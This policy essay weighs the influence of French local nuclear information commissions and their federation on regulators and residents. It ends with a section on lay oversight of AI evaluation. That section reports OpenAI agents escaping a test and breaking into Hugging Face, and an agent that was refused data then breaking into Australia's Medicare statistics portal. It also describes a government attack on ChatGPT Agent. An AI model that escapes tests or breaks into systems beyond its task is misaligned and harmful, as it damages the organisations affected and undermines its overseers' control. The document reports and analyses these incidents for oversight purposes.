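The Bure committee has had some success on health, too. Since its creation, it has asked for the local population's health to be recorded before the repository opens, so that researchers can look for changes later. It joined the prefecture, the regional health agency, ASNR and the national public health agency in a working group, which recommended setting up an observatory. The observatory is meant to describe the health of about 60,000 people living within 25 kilometres, a radius since extended to 50, and compare it with that of a similar population elsewhere. This is a better answer than a webinar, and it depended on starting early, because the comparison over time needs measurements from before the waste arrives.

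### Running reactors beyond 60 years

During the discussions on the fourth and fifth reviews, some participants repeatedly asked when a reactor would be too old to continue, a question that a ten-year review doesn't settle. In November 2024, ANCCLI asked in writing about the "criteria and limits" that would force a permanent shutdown. ASNR notes that others see long operation as a source of competitive low-carbon electricity. The authority says it wants to hear from all of them, but only about safety.

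ASNR began its technical examination in 2025 and opened a dialogue with the public at the end of that year. A group of people from different backgrounds helped it decide which issues to debate and how to run the discussions. The plan also provided for national and local workshops and an online consultation open to everyone. Ordinary residents can therefore join this dialogue more easily than the one on Cigéo, which depended on about forty regular participants.

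ASNR had a draft opinion ready in October 2026. According to La Gazette France's *Nucléaire*, the authority's president, Pierre-Marie Abadie, said that, on current knowledge, EDF had means of dealing with any obstacle ASNR had found to operation beyond 60 years. EDF still had to do substantial work on several technical subjects to confirm that those means would be effective. ASNR presented the draft to Parliament's office for evaluating science and technology on 22 October, according to *32 réacteurs, 60 ans* (2026). The public has until 2 December to comment, and ASNR will issue its final opinion afterwards.

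Abadie insisted that this was neither an early authorisation nor an early version of the 60-year review. The 32 reactors most immediately affected entered service between 1978 and 1987, so the oldest will reach 60 in 2038. He said the process was starting early because the authorities might otherwise one day have to choose between safety and the electricity supply. EDF brought 56 reactors into service over about fifteen years, so without extensions it could lose much of its fleet over a similarly short period. A regulator that found a serious problem then would be under great pressure to tolerate it.

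The experts took up at least part of the participants' question. They looked for anything that could rule out longer operation, especially ageing in parts that EDF would find difficult or impossible to replace. Abadie named the reactor vessel, the concrete pit around it and some bends in the primary circuit's pipes. He thought that climate change was perhaps the most uncertain subject over the long term, but that EDF could adapt to it, for example by changing equipment or reinforcing the reservoirs upstream of a plant.

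Turning a list of ageing parts into a rule for closing a reactor requires a measurement and a limit, such as the amount of neutron damage at which EDF must shut a vessel down for good. GSIEN asked for something close to this at Fessenheim in 2010. A commission could use the current consultation to ask ASNR for such a limit on each part that EDF can't replace. Agreeing on these limits would be easier now than in 2037, when the electricity supply would depend on the decision.

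### Watching an inspection

Inspections let commission members see the authority at work inside the plant, whereas technical dialogue is about files. ASNR already invites some commissions to send observers to inspections, and in its roadmap it envisages inviting all of them.

The authority's regional division and the commission would agree which inspections to open to observers from the commission, taking account of what interests the members. Inspectors meet the observers beforehand to explain the inspection's purpose and constraints. On the day, the inspector remains in charge and the observers watch. A debriefing afterwards helps them make sense of what they saw. They then report to a meeting of their commission, where inspectors can explain particular points and answer members' questions.

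Most people can tell when a manager is avoiding a question and whether the inspector insists on an answer, even if they lack the engineering training to tell whether a valve is sound. Without observers, commissions know inspections mainly from the follow-up letter, which the authority writes itself. Dubois told the December conference that observers had been able to attend the exchanges between the parties. Attending these exchanges is probably the most useful part of observing, since it lets a commission judge the regulator as well as the plant.

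The offer has significant conditions. ASNR would limit the number of observed inspections each year so that it can prepare observers properly. Radiation protection may keep them out of some areas. The operator must also agree to their presence, although it cannot refuse the inspectors. An operator on bad terms with its commission could refuse just when members most wanted to come. Requiring consent also seems hard to combine with surprise inspections, because asking for it would alert the operator, unless the operator had already agreed to accept observers at any time. ASNR could discourage refusals by publishing them.

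Inspectors and plant staff may also behave differently when observed. One visit is therefore weak evidence of how the authority normally inspects. The same observers would learn more by attending several inspections on different subjects and comparing what they saw with the follow-up letters.

ASNR's divisions already send those letters to the commissions' project officers and encourage them to pass them on to every member. This works only where there is a project officer, and most commissions had none in 2018. The authority has planned a webinar for the last quarter of 2026 on how inspections work, how to read the letters and how to follow the operators' replies. Following the replies may be the most valuable of these skills, because a letter lists what the operator must correct, and a commission needs to know whether the operator has corrected it.

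Members can also help to monitor the environment. In 2026, a network of environmental correspondents from the commissions started work, with training on how to find and use existing measurements. ASNR may later let the correspondents take samples. They would then have some choice over where the samples came from, but ASNR would still analyse them.

### One authority instead of two

While ASN and IRSN were separate, a commission could compare IRSN's opinion with ASN's decision. If ASN had asked EDF for less than IRSN recommended, members knew what to ask about. Critics of the merger feared losing this comparison, because experts and decision-makers who shared an employer might settle their disagreements informally, and outsiders would see only the agreed result.

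The government, by contrast, said when it presented the bill that the reorganisation should bring greater transparency towards the public, as HCTISN (2023) noted in its analysis. ASN's duty of transparency would extend to everything the new authority did, including expert assessment and research. Supporters also expected a single body to involve the public more smoothly, from research through to inspection. ASNR itself now argues that the merger allows a more continuous dialogue that is easier to follow.

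In its opinion on the bill, ANCCLI (2024) proposed that the law include a safeguard in the form of a special commission on transparency and the governance of nuclear safety, under HCTISN and Parliament's science office. The commission would have checked that the new authority's internal rules kept both expert assessment and decision-making open to society, and would have heard regularly from the local commissions. The environment code now provides part of this safeguard. It requires ASNR to tell HCTISN and Parliament's science office which subjects it will involve the public in and how, and then to report back to them.

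ANCCLI's tone had changed by the end of the merger's first year. Delalonde, its president, told the December conference that exchanges about Cigéo with the new authority, ASNR, had intensified and that ASNR had continued to make its experts available. Noiville, HCTISN's chair, recalled that many people, including her own committee, had feared the 2024 law would reduce openness. She was pleased that Abadie had since asked HCTISN to help with the roadmap.

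ASNR has published its expert opinions in monthly batches since the first months after the merger (ASNR, 2025), and the February 2026 batch appeared on 9 April, according to its website. For the critics, it matters just as much that an opinion comes out before the related decision, when a commission can use it to argue its case, because afterwards it is mostly of historical interest. A batch that appears almost six weeks after the month has ended could easily be too late. ASNR could show whether its opinions come out in time by printing the date of the related decision next to each one.

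It is also too early to judge the merger by its first year. Dubois said in December 2025 that ASNR had kept the technical departments of ASN and IRSN as they were while it designed a more integrated organisation, which it hoped to have in a little under a year. The Cigéo dialogue therefore finished under much the same arrangements as it had started. An audience member suggested an independent report on the merger after two years. Dubois and Abadie answered other audience questions, but the record contains no reply to this suggestion.

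Funding may affect the dialogue more than how the authority is organised. Public Sénat's *Sûreté nucléaire* reports Abadie's warning that the authority's €135 million budget for running costs and investment, which excludes salaries, faces a cut of a quarter over three years. He expected the savings to come from research, but an authority short of money may also find it hard to spare engineers for evening meetings that no law requires. The commissions are short of money too. In 2025, for the first time, they requested more in grants than the State had budgeted.

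### HCTISN's opinion and ASNR's reply

ASNR asked HCTISN to examine its plans for openness and look for blind spots. About fifteen HCTISN members, drawn from all the groups on the committee, met six times, and HCTISN adopted its opinion no. 18 on 9 April 2026. On 5 May, ASNR presented a draft roadmap and explained how it had taken the recommendations into account. It published the final version in June and, in its announcement, also credited proposals from the commissions and ANCCLI (ASNR, 2026).

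The main change ASNR describes in response is that it will identify important subjects together with HCTISN, starting from what people near the sites ask for, particularly through the commissions. The two bodies will hold a structured discussion every year to set priorities and consider how to reach different audiences, and they can add subjects in between. ASNR still decides which dialogues to run, but if it turns down a subject that several commissions have asked for, it will have to explain why to HCTISN, which publishes its opinions.

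In the roadmap, ASNR openly acknowledges some of the problems after twenty years of dialogue. It lists three points to watch, which critics of the dialogue would probably choose too: the number of requests that participants receive, the narrow range of people who take part, and the link between what they say and what the authority decides.

### Independent judgement or dependence

A commission member who spends three years learning about a repository from the regulator's experts may adopt their view of which questions matter, just as a member trained by EDF may adopt EDF's. This can happen even if the experts are honest and generous with their time.

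There is some evidence against this worry. The abandonment scenario gave Andra something new to study. ANCCLI was still asking about limits on a reactor's life after nearly ten years of explanations from the authority's experts, which suggests that its members hadn't simply absorbed the official view. ASNR has also kept ASN's commitment to more independent expertise outside the authority, which would be an odd aim if it wanted outsiders simply to accept its views.

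On the other hand, the authority chooses most of the subjects, supplies the experts and helps to pay participants' costs. It also limits discussion to safety, which is its job, but this excludes the question of whether France should run old reactors or bury waste at all. Some opponents will see little point in three years of meetings on those terms. If they stay away, the regular participants will tend to be people who already accept the terms.

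The favourable verdicts may be right, but they come largely from the organisers, who have an interest in the dialogues being seen to work. Delalonde credits the Cigéo dialogue with helping the commissions to build expertise and make informed contributions, and ASNR believes that twenty years of dialogue have improved its own work. In June 2026, ASNR was still developing a way to evaluate the impact of its dialogues.

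That evaluation could easily measure the wrong thing, because attendance, satisfaction and the number of contributions would all look good even if participants had become dependent on the experts. A better test would be to give the same file to a group that had been through the dialogue and to specialists with no ties to ASNR, then compare their questions. If the specialists kept raising serious problems that the group had stopped asking about, this would suggest that the dialogue had made participants too reliant on the experts' judgment.

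## Whether the commissions change decisions or public knowledge

A commission can stay independent of the experts who teach it and still have no effect, because the authority is free to reject its opinions and residents may never learn that it exists. There is little evidence that the commissions influence either decisions or public knowledge. But one 2024 opinion from their federation, ANCCLI, is documented well enough to compare what the federation requested with what the authority then did.

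### When a commission gives an opinion

The laws of 2006 and 2015 require the authorities to consult a commission on some subjects. On others, the authorities may consult it, or the commission may comment without being asked.

| Subject | What the commission can do |
|---|---|
| A project at the site that needs a public inquiry | The authority or the ministers must consult it |
| Any other project at the site | The authority or the ministers may consult it |
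| Campaigns telling people in the emergency zone about accident risks | The organisers must consult it beforehand |
| Revision of the off-site emergency plan | It may give an opinion |
| Any question about safety or radiation at the site | It may refer the question to the authority, the ministers or HCTISN |

Public inquiries cover new installations, dismantling and the later safety reviews of power reactors, so a commission has a formal chance to comment before most big decisions about its site.

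A commission's opinions are not binding. An authority that skipped a compulsory consultation would give opponents an argument in court, but once it has asked for an opinion, it can lawfully decide the opposite, and the articles on the commissions don't require it to give reasons. A commission's referrals aren't binding either. The nuclear safety authority and the ministers can act on a referral if they agree with it, while HCTISN can only add its own opinion.

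A commission may get a fuller written explanation from the authority by commenting in a public consultation than by sending a formal opinion. When the authority consults the public on a draft decision, it publishes a summary of the comments and explains how it took them into account, according to ASNR's roadmap. ANCCLI commented in such a consultation in 2024.

### What ANCCLI asked for in 2024

The fifth periodic review will set the conditions under which EDF's thirty-two 900-megawatt reactors can run past 50 years. The review was at its earliest stage in October 2024, when ASN gave the public four weeks to comment on a draft letter telling EDF what to examine, with 27 numbered demands.

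ANCCLI called the consultation period far too short. Its safety group wrote a 12-page opinion, which its board approved. ASN received the opinion on 15 November, four days after the consultation closed, but still took it into account. ANCCLI had reviewed the demands one by one. It had no comment on eleven, fully supported one, and asked questions or proposed changes on the other fifteen. Many of its proposals concerned deadlines.

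Deadlines matter because if EDF finishes a study too late, it may not be able to make the resulting repairs until the next review, ten years later. EDF had planned to leave most of the changes arising from its studies of flooding inside the plant until the sixth review. ASN had already refused this in its draft, and ANCCLI agreed with the refusal.

ASN sent EDF the final letter on 10 December. The table compares this letter, ASN's *Orientations de la phase générique du cinquième réexamen périodique* (2024), with ANCCLI's requests on accident risks. "New" means the wording was not in the draft ASN published under the same title in October.

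| Subject | ANCCLI's request | ASN's final letter |
|---|---|---|
| Groundwater model at Cruas | A deadline that leaves time for changes to the plant | New: a timetable compatible with making the changes during this review |
| Waves at Blayais, wind at river sites | The same | New: the same |
| Non-radiological risks on the sites | A deadline | New: EDF must send its method by the end of 2026 |
| Pipe bends attached to the reactor vessel | A separate demand, with a deadline for EDF's justification | New: EDF must send its files well ahead of the ten-year inspections. No separate demand |
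| Formula for how fast vessels become brittle | A precise date, and a list of the vessels with small margins | New: EDF commits to mid-2025 instead of "2025". No list |
| Earthquake study at Tricastin | Earlier than mid-2027 | Still mid-2027 |
| Flooding inside the plant | A precise date | No date |
| Choice of equipment checks | A committee with staff representatives | No committee |

ASN moved at least part of the way towards ANCCLI on five of the eight subjects. That would be a good result for an organisation with no vote if ANCCLI caused the changes, but ASN didn't say why it made them. ASN's draft already used a very similar phrase about timetables for the studies of internal flooding, so somebody at ASN may simply have noticed during revision that the demands on Cruas and Blayais needed the same phrase.

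The deadline for non-radiological risks is probably the best candidate for real influence, because ANCCLI asked for a deadline and got one. The sentence on the pipe bends is another candidate. These bends are so close to the reactor that EDF doesn't currently think it feasible to replace them, and ASN doubted that some were strong enough to stay in service after the next ten-year inspection. EDF must now make its case early enough for somebody to check it.

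### What would have happened anyway

Some of the changes went against what ANCCLI wanted or had nothing to do with it. The clearest example of a weaker text concerns dangerous industry near the power stations. EDF says it has trouble finding out what neighbouring companies store. In October ASN wanted EDF to write protective measures into its safety case whenever it couldn't reliably rule out a danger to the plant. In December ASN only asked EDF to assess whether it needed such measures. In its comment, ANCCLI had said that the State or the neighbouring companies ought to be able to supply the data, some of which it thought was already public, but it had not asked ASN to require less of EDF.

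ASN also extended the deadlines for two other demands, giving EDF six more months to describe its improvements to the Bugey reactors, whose design is older than the rest, and five more months to plan a check of the data behind its flooding studies. The December letter mentions an EDF decision about additional control rods at Bugey that is missing from the draft. This suggests that EDF and ASN were still exchanging information while the public was commenting. EDF talks to ASN all year, so a four-week consultation is a small part of what ASN hears.

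The largest safety gain between October and December seems to have come from ASN's own experts. It concerns a filter that reduces radioactive releases if operators have to vent the reactor building after a meltdown. In October ASN wanted EDF to continue research, with possible installation at the sixth review. In December it told EDF to start developing a better filter for all its reactors, install it as soon as industrial constraints allowed, and propose a timetable within two years. ASN cited recent work by its standing group of experts on the 1,300-megawatt reactors. ANCCLI's comments on accident risks don't mention the filter.

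ASN did publicly credit the consultation with one addition, in its *Synthèse des observations sur le dossier d'EDF et le projet de position*. After several contributors reminded it of the safety levels agreed by WENRA, an association of Western European nuclear regulators, ASN added a demand that EDF check its reactors against the latest version of those levels. But this point doesn't appear in ANCCLI's comments on the individual demands either. Other contributors included the city of Vienna, the Austrian government, the anti-nuclear network Sortir du nucléaire and GSIEN, the group of scientists that had reviewed Fessenheim.

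This addition does show that a few well-informed comments can change a text without public pressure behind them. Of the 60 contributors, 47 were in favour and ten against. Many of the supporters wrote about energy policy, which is outside ASN's remit. ASN described the critical comments as few but very well argued.

### The answers ANCCLI got

A rejected request can still be worth making if the authority has to explain why it said no. ANCCLI wanted EDF's regional climate monitoring to include storms, tornadoes, snow and hail as well as rain and heat. ASN replied that nobody had established a link in mainland France between climate change and hazards other than rain, low rivers, sea level and high temperatures. It added that its letter already required EDF to follow the other hazards in a different way. When ANCCLI asked about human error as a cause of flooding, ASN answered that the studies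 already included valves left open by mistake. A commission can ask an independent expert to check either answer.

ANCCLI also thought EDF should use the dismantling of Fessenheim to check its predictions about ageing. The request was sensible, but ASN said that sampling of the old reactor vessels was already planned, so ANCCLI can't take credit for it.

Other answers from ASN were weaker. ANCCLI asked for a plain-language statement of each reactor's condition, listing the faults found earlier and the repairs still to come. ASN pointed to the annex of a 2021 decision, an explanatory booklet, EDF's yearly reports and the file for each reactor's public inquiry. A reader could perhaps compile the list from these documents, given a week. ANCCLI had also complained that neither EDF nor ASN mentioned MOX, a fuel made partly from recycled plutonium, and ASN did not mention it in its published answers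 either.

ANCCLI wanted to know what technical limits would force a reactor to close for good. ASN instead explained, correctly, who can close one. ASN can suspend a reactor in cases of serious and imminent danger, EDF must stop a reactor if it can't meet ASN's requirements, and the government can close one for reasons of energy policy. ANCCLI had to pursue the technical limits in the later discussions on running reactors beyond 60 years.

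ANCCLI also objected to the wording of EDF's promise to improve protection "as far as possible" in economically acceptable conditions. It said that the articles of the environment code it quoted contain no such qualification and that nobody could measure it objectively. ASN used the same phrase in its published answers to describe what the fourth review had achieved.

ANCCLI probably tightened some deadlines but didn't change the direction of the review. ASN judged EDF's general approach relevant in both versions of the letter. In its annual report for 2024, ASN summed up the priorities as conformity, ageing and climate change, all of which were in the draft. The authority met ANCCLI to discuss the opinion in March 2025, three months after EDF had received its instructions, so the meeting could only be used to explain the result.

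The authority may have learned something about timing, since it promises in its 2026 roadmap to try to lengthen consultations when participants ask and the subject justifies it. In 2025 ANCCLI wrote 13 pages on the 1,300-megawatt reactors, the first of which reach 40 years in 2026. That consultation concerned a draft decision imposing requirements on EDF, so a similar comparison of the draft and final versions would be a stricter test.

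A national federation with its own experts also did this work, so it is weak evidence of what happens to an opinion from a single commission with hardly any staff.

### The new reactors at Penly

The Paluel-Penly commission, on the Normandy coast, could provide that evidence. EDF plans to build two EPR2 reactors at Penly, and the authorities must consult the commission about them. Its opinion could address matters local people know well, such as the cliffs, the roads and the number of workers needing housing, although only some of these concern nuclear safety.

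It is too early to credit the commission with any change to the project. The activity on record is educational. According to ASNR, a speaker at the commissions' conference in December 2025 described a three-day event at Penly the previous May. The speaker said that the organisers had done everything themselves, that 700 pupils came, and that there were stands on how to take iodine tablets. They planned to repeat it at Paluel. Such events are useful to people who already live near reactors, but they don't affect what EDF builds.

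The commission's influence will be hard to isolate even after the authorisation. Large nuclear projects go through a national public debate, the operator's consultations and the prefecture's public inquiry. ASNR takes care that its own discussions don't interfere with those debates. If EDF raises a sea wall by a metre, residents, associations, councils, ASNR's experts and the commission could all say they had asked for it. The commission would have a better claim if it had published specific requests before ASNR drafted its opinion.

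### Wider emergency plans

In one case the government moved towards a change that the commissions' federation, ANCCLI, had asked for. After Fukushima, ANCCLI wanted the off-site emergency plans around power stations to reach 80 kilometres, and in 2016 the government announced that it would extend them from 10 kilometres to 20.

Measured by area, ANCCLI got about 5% of the extension it wanted. Increasing the radius from 10 to 20 kilometres made the zone four times as large, while the 80 kilometres ANCCLI wanted would have made it 64 times as large.

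ANCCLI would probably have got the extension to 20 kilometres without asking for it. Japan had evacuated everyone within 20 kilometres of Fukushima. In 2014 Europe's nuclear safety and radiation protection authorities jointly recommended that countries prepare to shelter people and give them iodine out to 20 kilometres, and the French government chose the same figure. The authorities also recommended a strategy for extending these two measures to 100 kilometres if necessary, which is closer to ANCCLI's position. ANCCLI may have helped to keep ministers' attention on the subject between 2011 and 2016, but the authorities' recommendation is enough to explain the government's choice.

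ANCCLI's request was reasonable if it meant that councils 60 kilometres away should know where their iodine is and whom to call. Preparing a full evacuation of the same area would be much less reasonable, since an 80-kilometre circle around Bugey includes all of Lyon. Extending a plan also achieves little if people don't collect their tablets, which is already a problem in the smaller zone.

### Few studies, and no audit

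There is little research on how much influence the commissions have, and it is getting old. The École des Mines thesis on the commissions' budgets covers what operators report but not what the authority decides. The 2005 study of the Bure committee's first independent review describes the order of events well, but it covers only one committee, and the people whose influence was in question contributed to it.

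Neither study can show how often a commission's opinion changes a decision. To find out, a researcher could collect every opinion the 35 commissions gave over five years, extract the specific requests, and compare the draft decisions with the final ones. The researcher would also have to interview the staff who revised the drafts. Otherwise, the researcher couldn't distinguish a change made because a commission asked for it from one that an engineer had already planned.

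In February 2023, during the debate on the bill to speed up reactor construction, a group of MPs proposed a yearly audit of the commissions' work. Under *Amendement n° CE191* (Fournier, Laernoes and colleagues, 2023), an independent outside body, which the government would designate by decree, would carry out the audit. The MPs argued that commissions that worked irregularly could harm environmental democracy and nuclear safety, and that publicly funded bodies should accept evaluation. They withdrew the amendment before the committee discussed it.

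An annual audit was perhaps too much for organisations this small. At the poorest commissions, an auditor could easily have cost more than the work being audited. An audit every five years, paid for nationally, would have avoided this. The proposal also didn't specify what the auditor should measure. An auditor can easily check that a commission holds its two meetings, but that doesn't show whether anybody listens to the commission.

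The committee did adopt a gentler text, *Amendement n° CE182* (Cordier, Cinieri and colleagues, 2023), though this did not by itself make it law. The amendment added the commissions' scope and resources to a list in the bill, with the stated aim of verifying that they had enough means to do their job. Fournier and colleagues had wanted to know whether the commissions were doing their work, while Cordier and colleagues wanted to know whether the State was giving them enough resources to do it. Both are fair questions, since a commission that fails the audit may well have lacked basic resources such as a secretary.

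### What residents know

The French seem to like the idea of bodies such as the commissions. ASNR cites the 2024 edition of the authority's survey on risk perception, in which 91% thought a pluralist organisation to deal with risky situations would be useful. But the question was general, and people could answer yes without knowing that such a body had been meeting nearby for thirty years.

Figures for how many residents know about their local commission are hard to find. Maïté Noé, vice-president of the commission at Cadarache, a CEA research centre in Provence, told the December 2025 conference that local people had known very little about the commission's role.

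Other speakers at the conference gave figures for their public outreach. The Gravelines commission takes an electric cargo tricycle covered in information about iodine tablets to markets and beaches. Its project officer, Camille Delaeter, said the tricycle started conversations faster than a table and chairs would. About a hundred people had come to talk at six markets, or roughly 17 at each. Most wanted to know how to get tablets or replace old ones. Radioactive iodine is most dangerous to children's thyroids, but the visitors' average age was between 60 and 70. Some of them presumably look after grandchildren.

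Small meetings reach even fewer people. The café evening near Golfech attracted 20 to 25. At Blayais, near Bordeaux, the commission and ASNR ran three workshops about a major nuclear accident. A speaker from Blayais said that people talked much more freely there than at a public meeting, but that six or seven people came in total.

Events for schools draw far more people. About 600 pupils came to a three-day exhibition near the Belleville power station in November 2024. The exhibition was the prefecture's idea, however, and the commission joined after planning had started. Teachers bring the pupils, so attendance doesn't measure public interest. School events may still be the best use of a commission's time, since a child who learns what the siren means can tell the rest of the family. Nobody at the conference reported testing what the pupils remembered.

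The federation's national figures have the same problem. ANCCLI (2025) reports that the commissions took an active part in more than 85 initiatives around the national resilience day, an annual event about preparing for disasters. That is a lot of work for organisations with so few staff, but the figure only counts activities. A short telephone survey in each zone, asking people whether they have iodine tablets and what they would do if the siren sounded, would be more informative.

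Interest has faded at some older sites. Michel Tindillère, of the commission at Dampierre on the Loire, recalled that the first public meetings on iodine had filled the rooms. Fewer people come now. He said that people near old, well-established sites showed almost no interest, even in a public inquiry on keeping the reactors running. They may trust the plant, believe their opinion wouldn't matter, or be busy, and low attendance alone doesn't show which.

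### Iodine tablets near Cadarache

The best evidence that a commission can make a practical difference to residents comes from Vinon-sur-Verdon, a small town near Cadarache. The local pharmacist didn't feel able to both hand out iodine tablets and explain them, and asked the commission for help. The commission advertised fixed days when its members would be there. Noé reported that they gave out 1,303 boxes to residents, 433 to schools and nurseries, and 1,844 to other places open to the public, whose managers showed no interest until the commission contacted them directly.

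The conversations may have been more useful than the boxes of iodine tablets. Many people didn't know what to do with their old tablets, and some had been taking iodine every time the Cadarache siren sounded. A leaflet had evidently failed to correct this misunderstanding, but a member of the commission could correct it in a minute.

It is also easier here than at ASN to separate the commission's effect from what would have happened anyway. The pharmacist could presumably have handed over some of the boxes alone, but had asked for help because nobody was available to explain them. The share of the town that the campaign reached is unknown without the total number of households.

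Nationally, the commissions have had much less success. Delalonde, ANCCLI's president, told the same conference that the distribution of tablets had been a failure for more than thirty years. The health authorities treat the tablet as a medicine, so it has to be distributed through pharmacies. He didn't object to that, but he said nothing connected the ministry to the pharmacists and that local elected officials had no part in the system. ANCCLI had made recommendations to the ministries, which by his account had trouble understanding them. It has since approached the pharmacists' professional body and the universities directly.

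The federation advised the government for years on a fairly simple problem without solving it, while the Cadarache commission made progress with a campaign in a pharmacy. The commission has presented the campaign to the interior and health ministries. Copying it elsewhere would need volunteers and a willing pharmacist in each town, and ANCCLI's Lheureux stressed that the commission had managed it only through its own efforts, with the prefect's agreement.

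### The case for waiting until something goes wrong

Supporters of the commissions can reply that quiet years are the wrong time to judge them. People who aren't worried about a plant have little reason to spend an evening discussing it. After an incident, they may want somebody other than the operator to ask questions. A commission that already knows the plant and how to reach its inspectors can start the next morning, while a council that had to create one would need months to appoint the members.

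This is a good argument for having a permanent body, but a less convincing excuse for one that nobody knows. Residents who have never heard of their commission won't think of calling it after an incident, and most commissions would struggle to answer many calls. In a serious accident the prefect directs the protection of the population, so the commission has to make its main contribution beforehand, by helping to ensure that people have iodine tablets at home and know when not to take them.

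The claim about incidents would be fairly easy to test. Each commission could record how many people attend its meetings and how many contact it, then compare the months before and after every event at level 1 or above on the INES scale. If attendance and contacts didn't rise after these events, the commissions would need another explanation for low attendance.

The argument also doesn't cover the public inquiry at Dampierre. Such an inquiry is residents' best chance to influence whether and how a reactor runs for another ten years, but it takes place when the reactor is working normally and hardly anybody is thinking about it. If residents don't take part, the authority hears mostly from EDF, a few associations and the commission, whose members have to guess what their neighbours would have said.

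## What a lay advisory body could add to oversight of AI evaluation

AI companies have nothing like the commissions, and nobody appears to have published a proposal to apply the French model to them. The companies do work with outside experts, and have let in more since the summer of 2026. A lay body would have to add something those experts don't provide.

### Who tests AI models

To evaluate an AI model, researchers typically give it a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some evaluations measure what the model can do, for example in hacking or biology, and others test for bad behaviour such as lying, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A developer can use the results to add safeguards or postpone a release. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR it was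 very hard to be sure that results meant much outside the test settings.

Developers evaluate their own models, and government institutes test some of them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute work with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, under voluntary agreements. In 2025 CAISI found two new security flaws that a committee of councillors would have missed. The flaws were in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and CAISI built them into an attack that succeeded about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

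Companies also bring in private evaluators, several of them nonprofits. Their access became a political issue after July 2026, when OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, which makes Claude, promised evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic let in a team from METR, a nonprofit, in October. OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November.

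The terms differ a good deal. The table below draws on Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). For Apollo's publication terms, it relies on *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi.

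| Evaluator and company | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff use internal systems much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits | Its findings, without a veto. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
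| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and records for four months, and staff whom OpenAI selects | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with less scope than METR had proposed | Terms not described |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance | Terms not described |
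| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models during training runs | Its findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

In the table, alignment means whether a model does what its developers intend. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards for good results.

Researchers immediately complained that OpenAI's terms fell short of its promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that nobody could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to other staff. This arrangement may work well,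 but an evaluator who has to ask for access is in a weaker position than a nuclear inspector.

### Who can compel an answer

The European Union has the strongest powers in this area. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand technical documents from providers of general-purpose AI models, run evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the questions were about independent evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release.

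If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. The Commission says it is building secure test environments for this purpose, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The office has also asked experts for advice on embedded evaluations in the European Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop. But lawyers disagree about how far the law applies to the incidents in which agents hacked other companies, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

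In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord in which they promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred.

These powers belong to public officials. A lay body would need a law of its own, or a regulator willing to share what it learned.

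### Documents and incident notices

The French duty to notify commissions of incidents depends on an operator that knows when something has gone wrong and a regulator to whom it must already declare events. Europe has such a regulator for AI, the AI Office, to which companies must report serious incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that OpenAI and Anthropic had done so. But she said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). On 6 November the AI Office asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

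Virkkunen's reason was that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, which would be a very odd explanation at a power station. An Australian case from the same summer shows how much this matters.

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending failed to get non-public data from one government institute. It then broke into the agency Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and read public and non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses government emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed.

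The right-hand column assumes that there was a duty to notify within three days of discovery and that the Australian government then reacted at the speed it actually did.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | With a three-day duty |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | No change |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | No change |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | By 15 August |
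| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | About 20 August |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear of it | About 24 August |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces it | About 29 August |

A duty to notify would have saved about 26 days. That matters because anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it in the meantime. But the portal stayed online for 88 days after the break-in, and the duty would not have shortened the 54 days that passed before OpenAI recorded the incident. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed with members of the Australian parliament that the breach might never have become known without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

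To shorten the first 54 days, a law would have to make companies monitor their agents in real time or search the records soon afterwards. This is expensive. OpenAI told the Australians it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to have its models review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. A lay body could reasonably ask how long the company now takes to notice a break-in and whether that time is falling.

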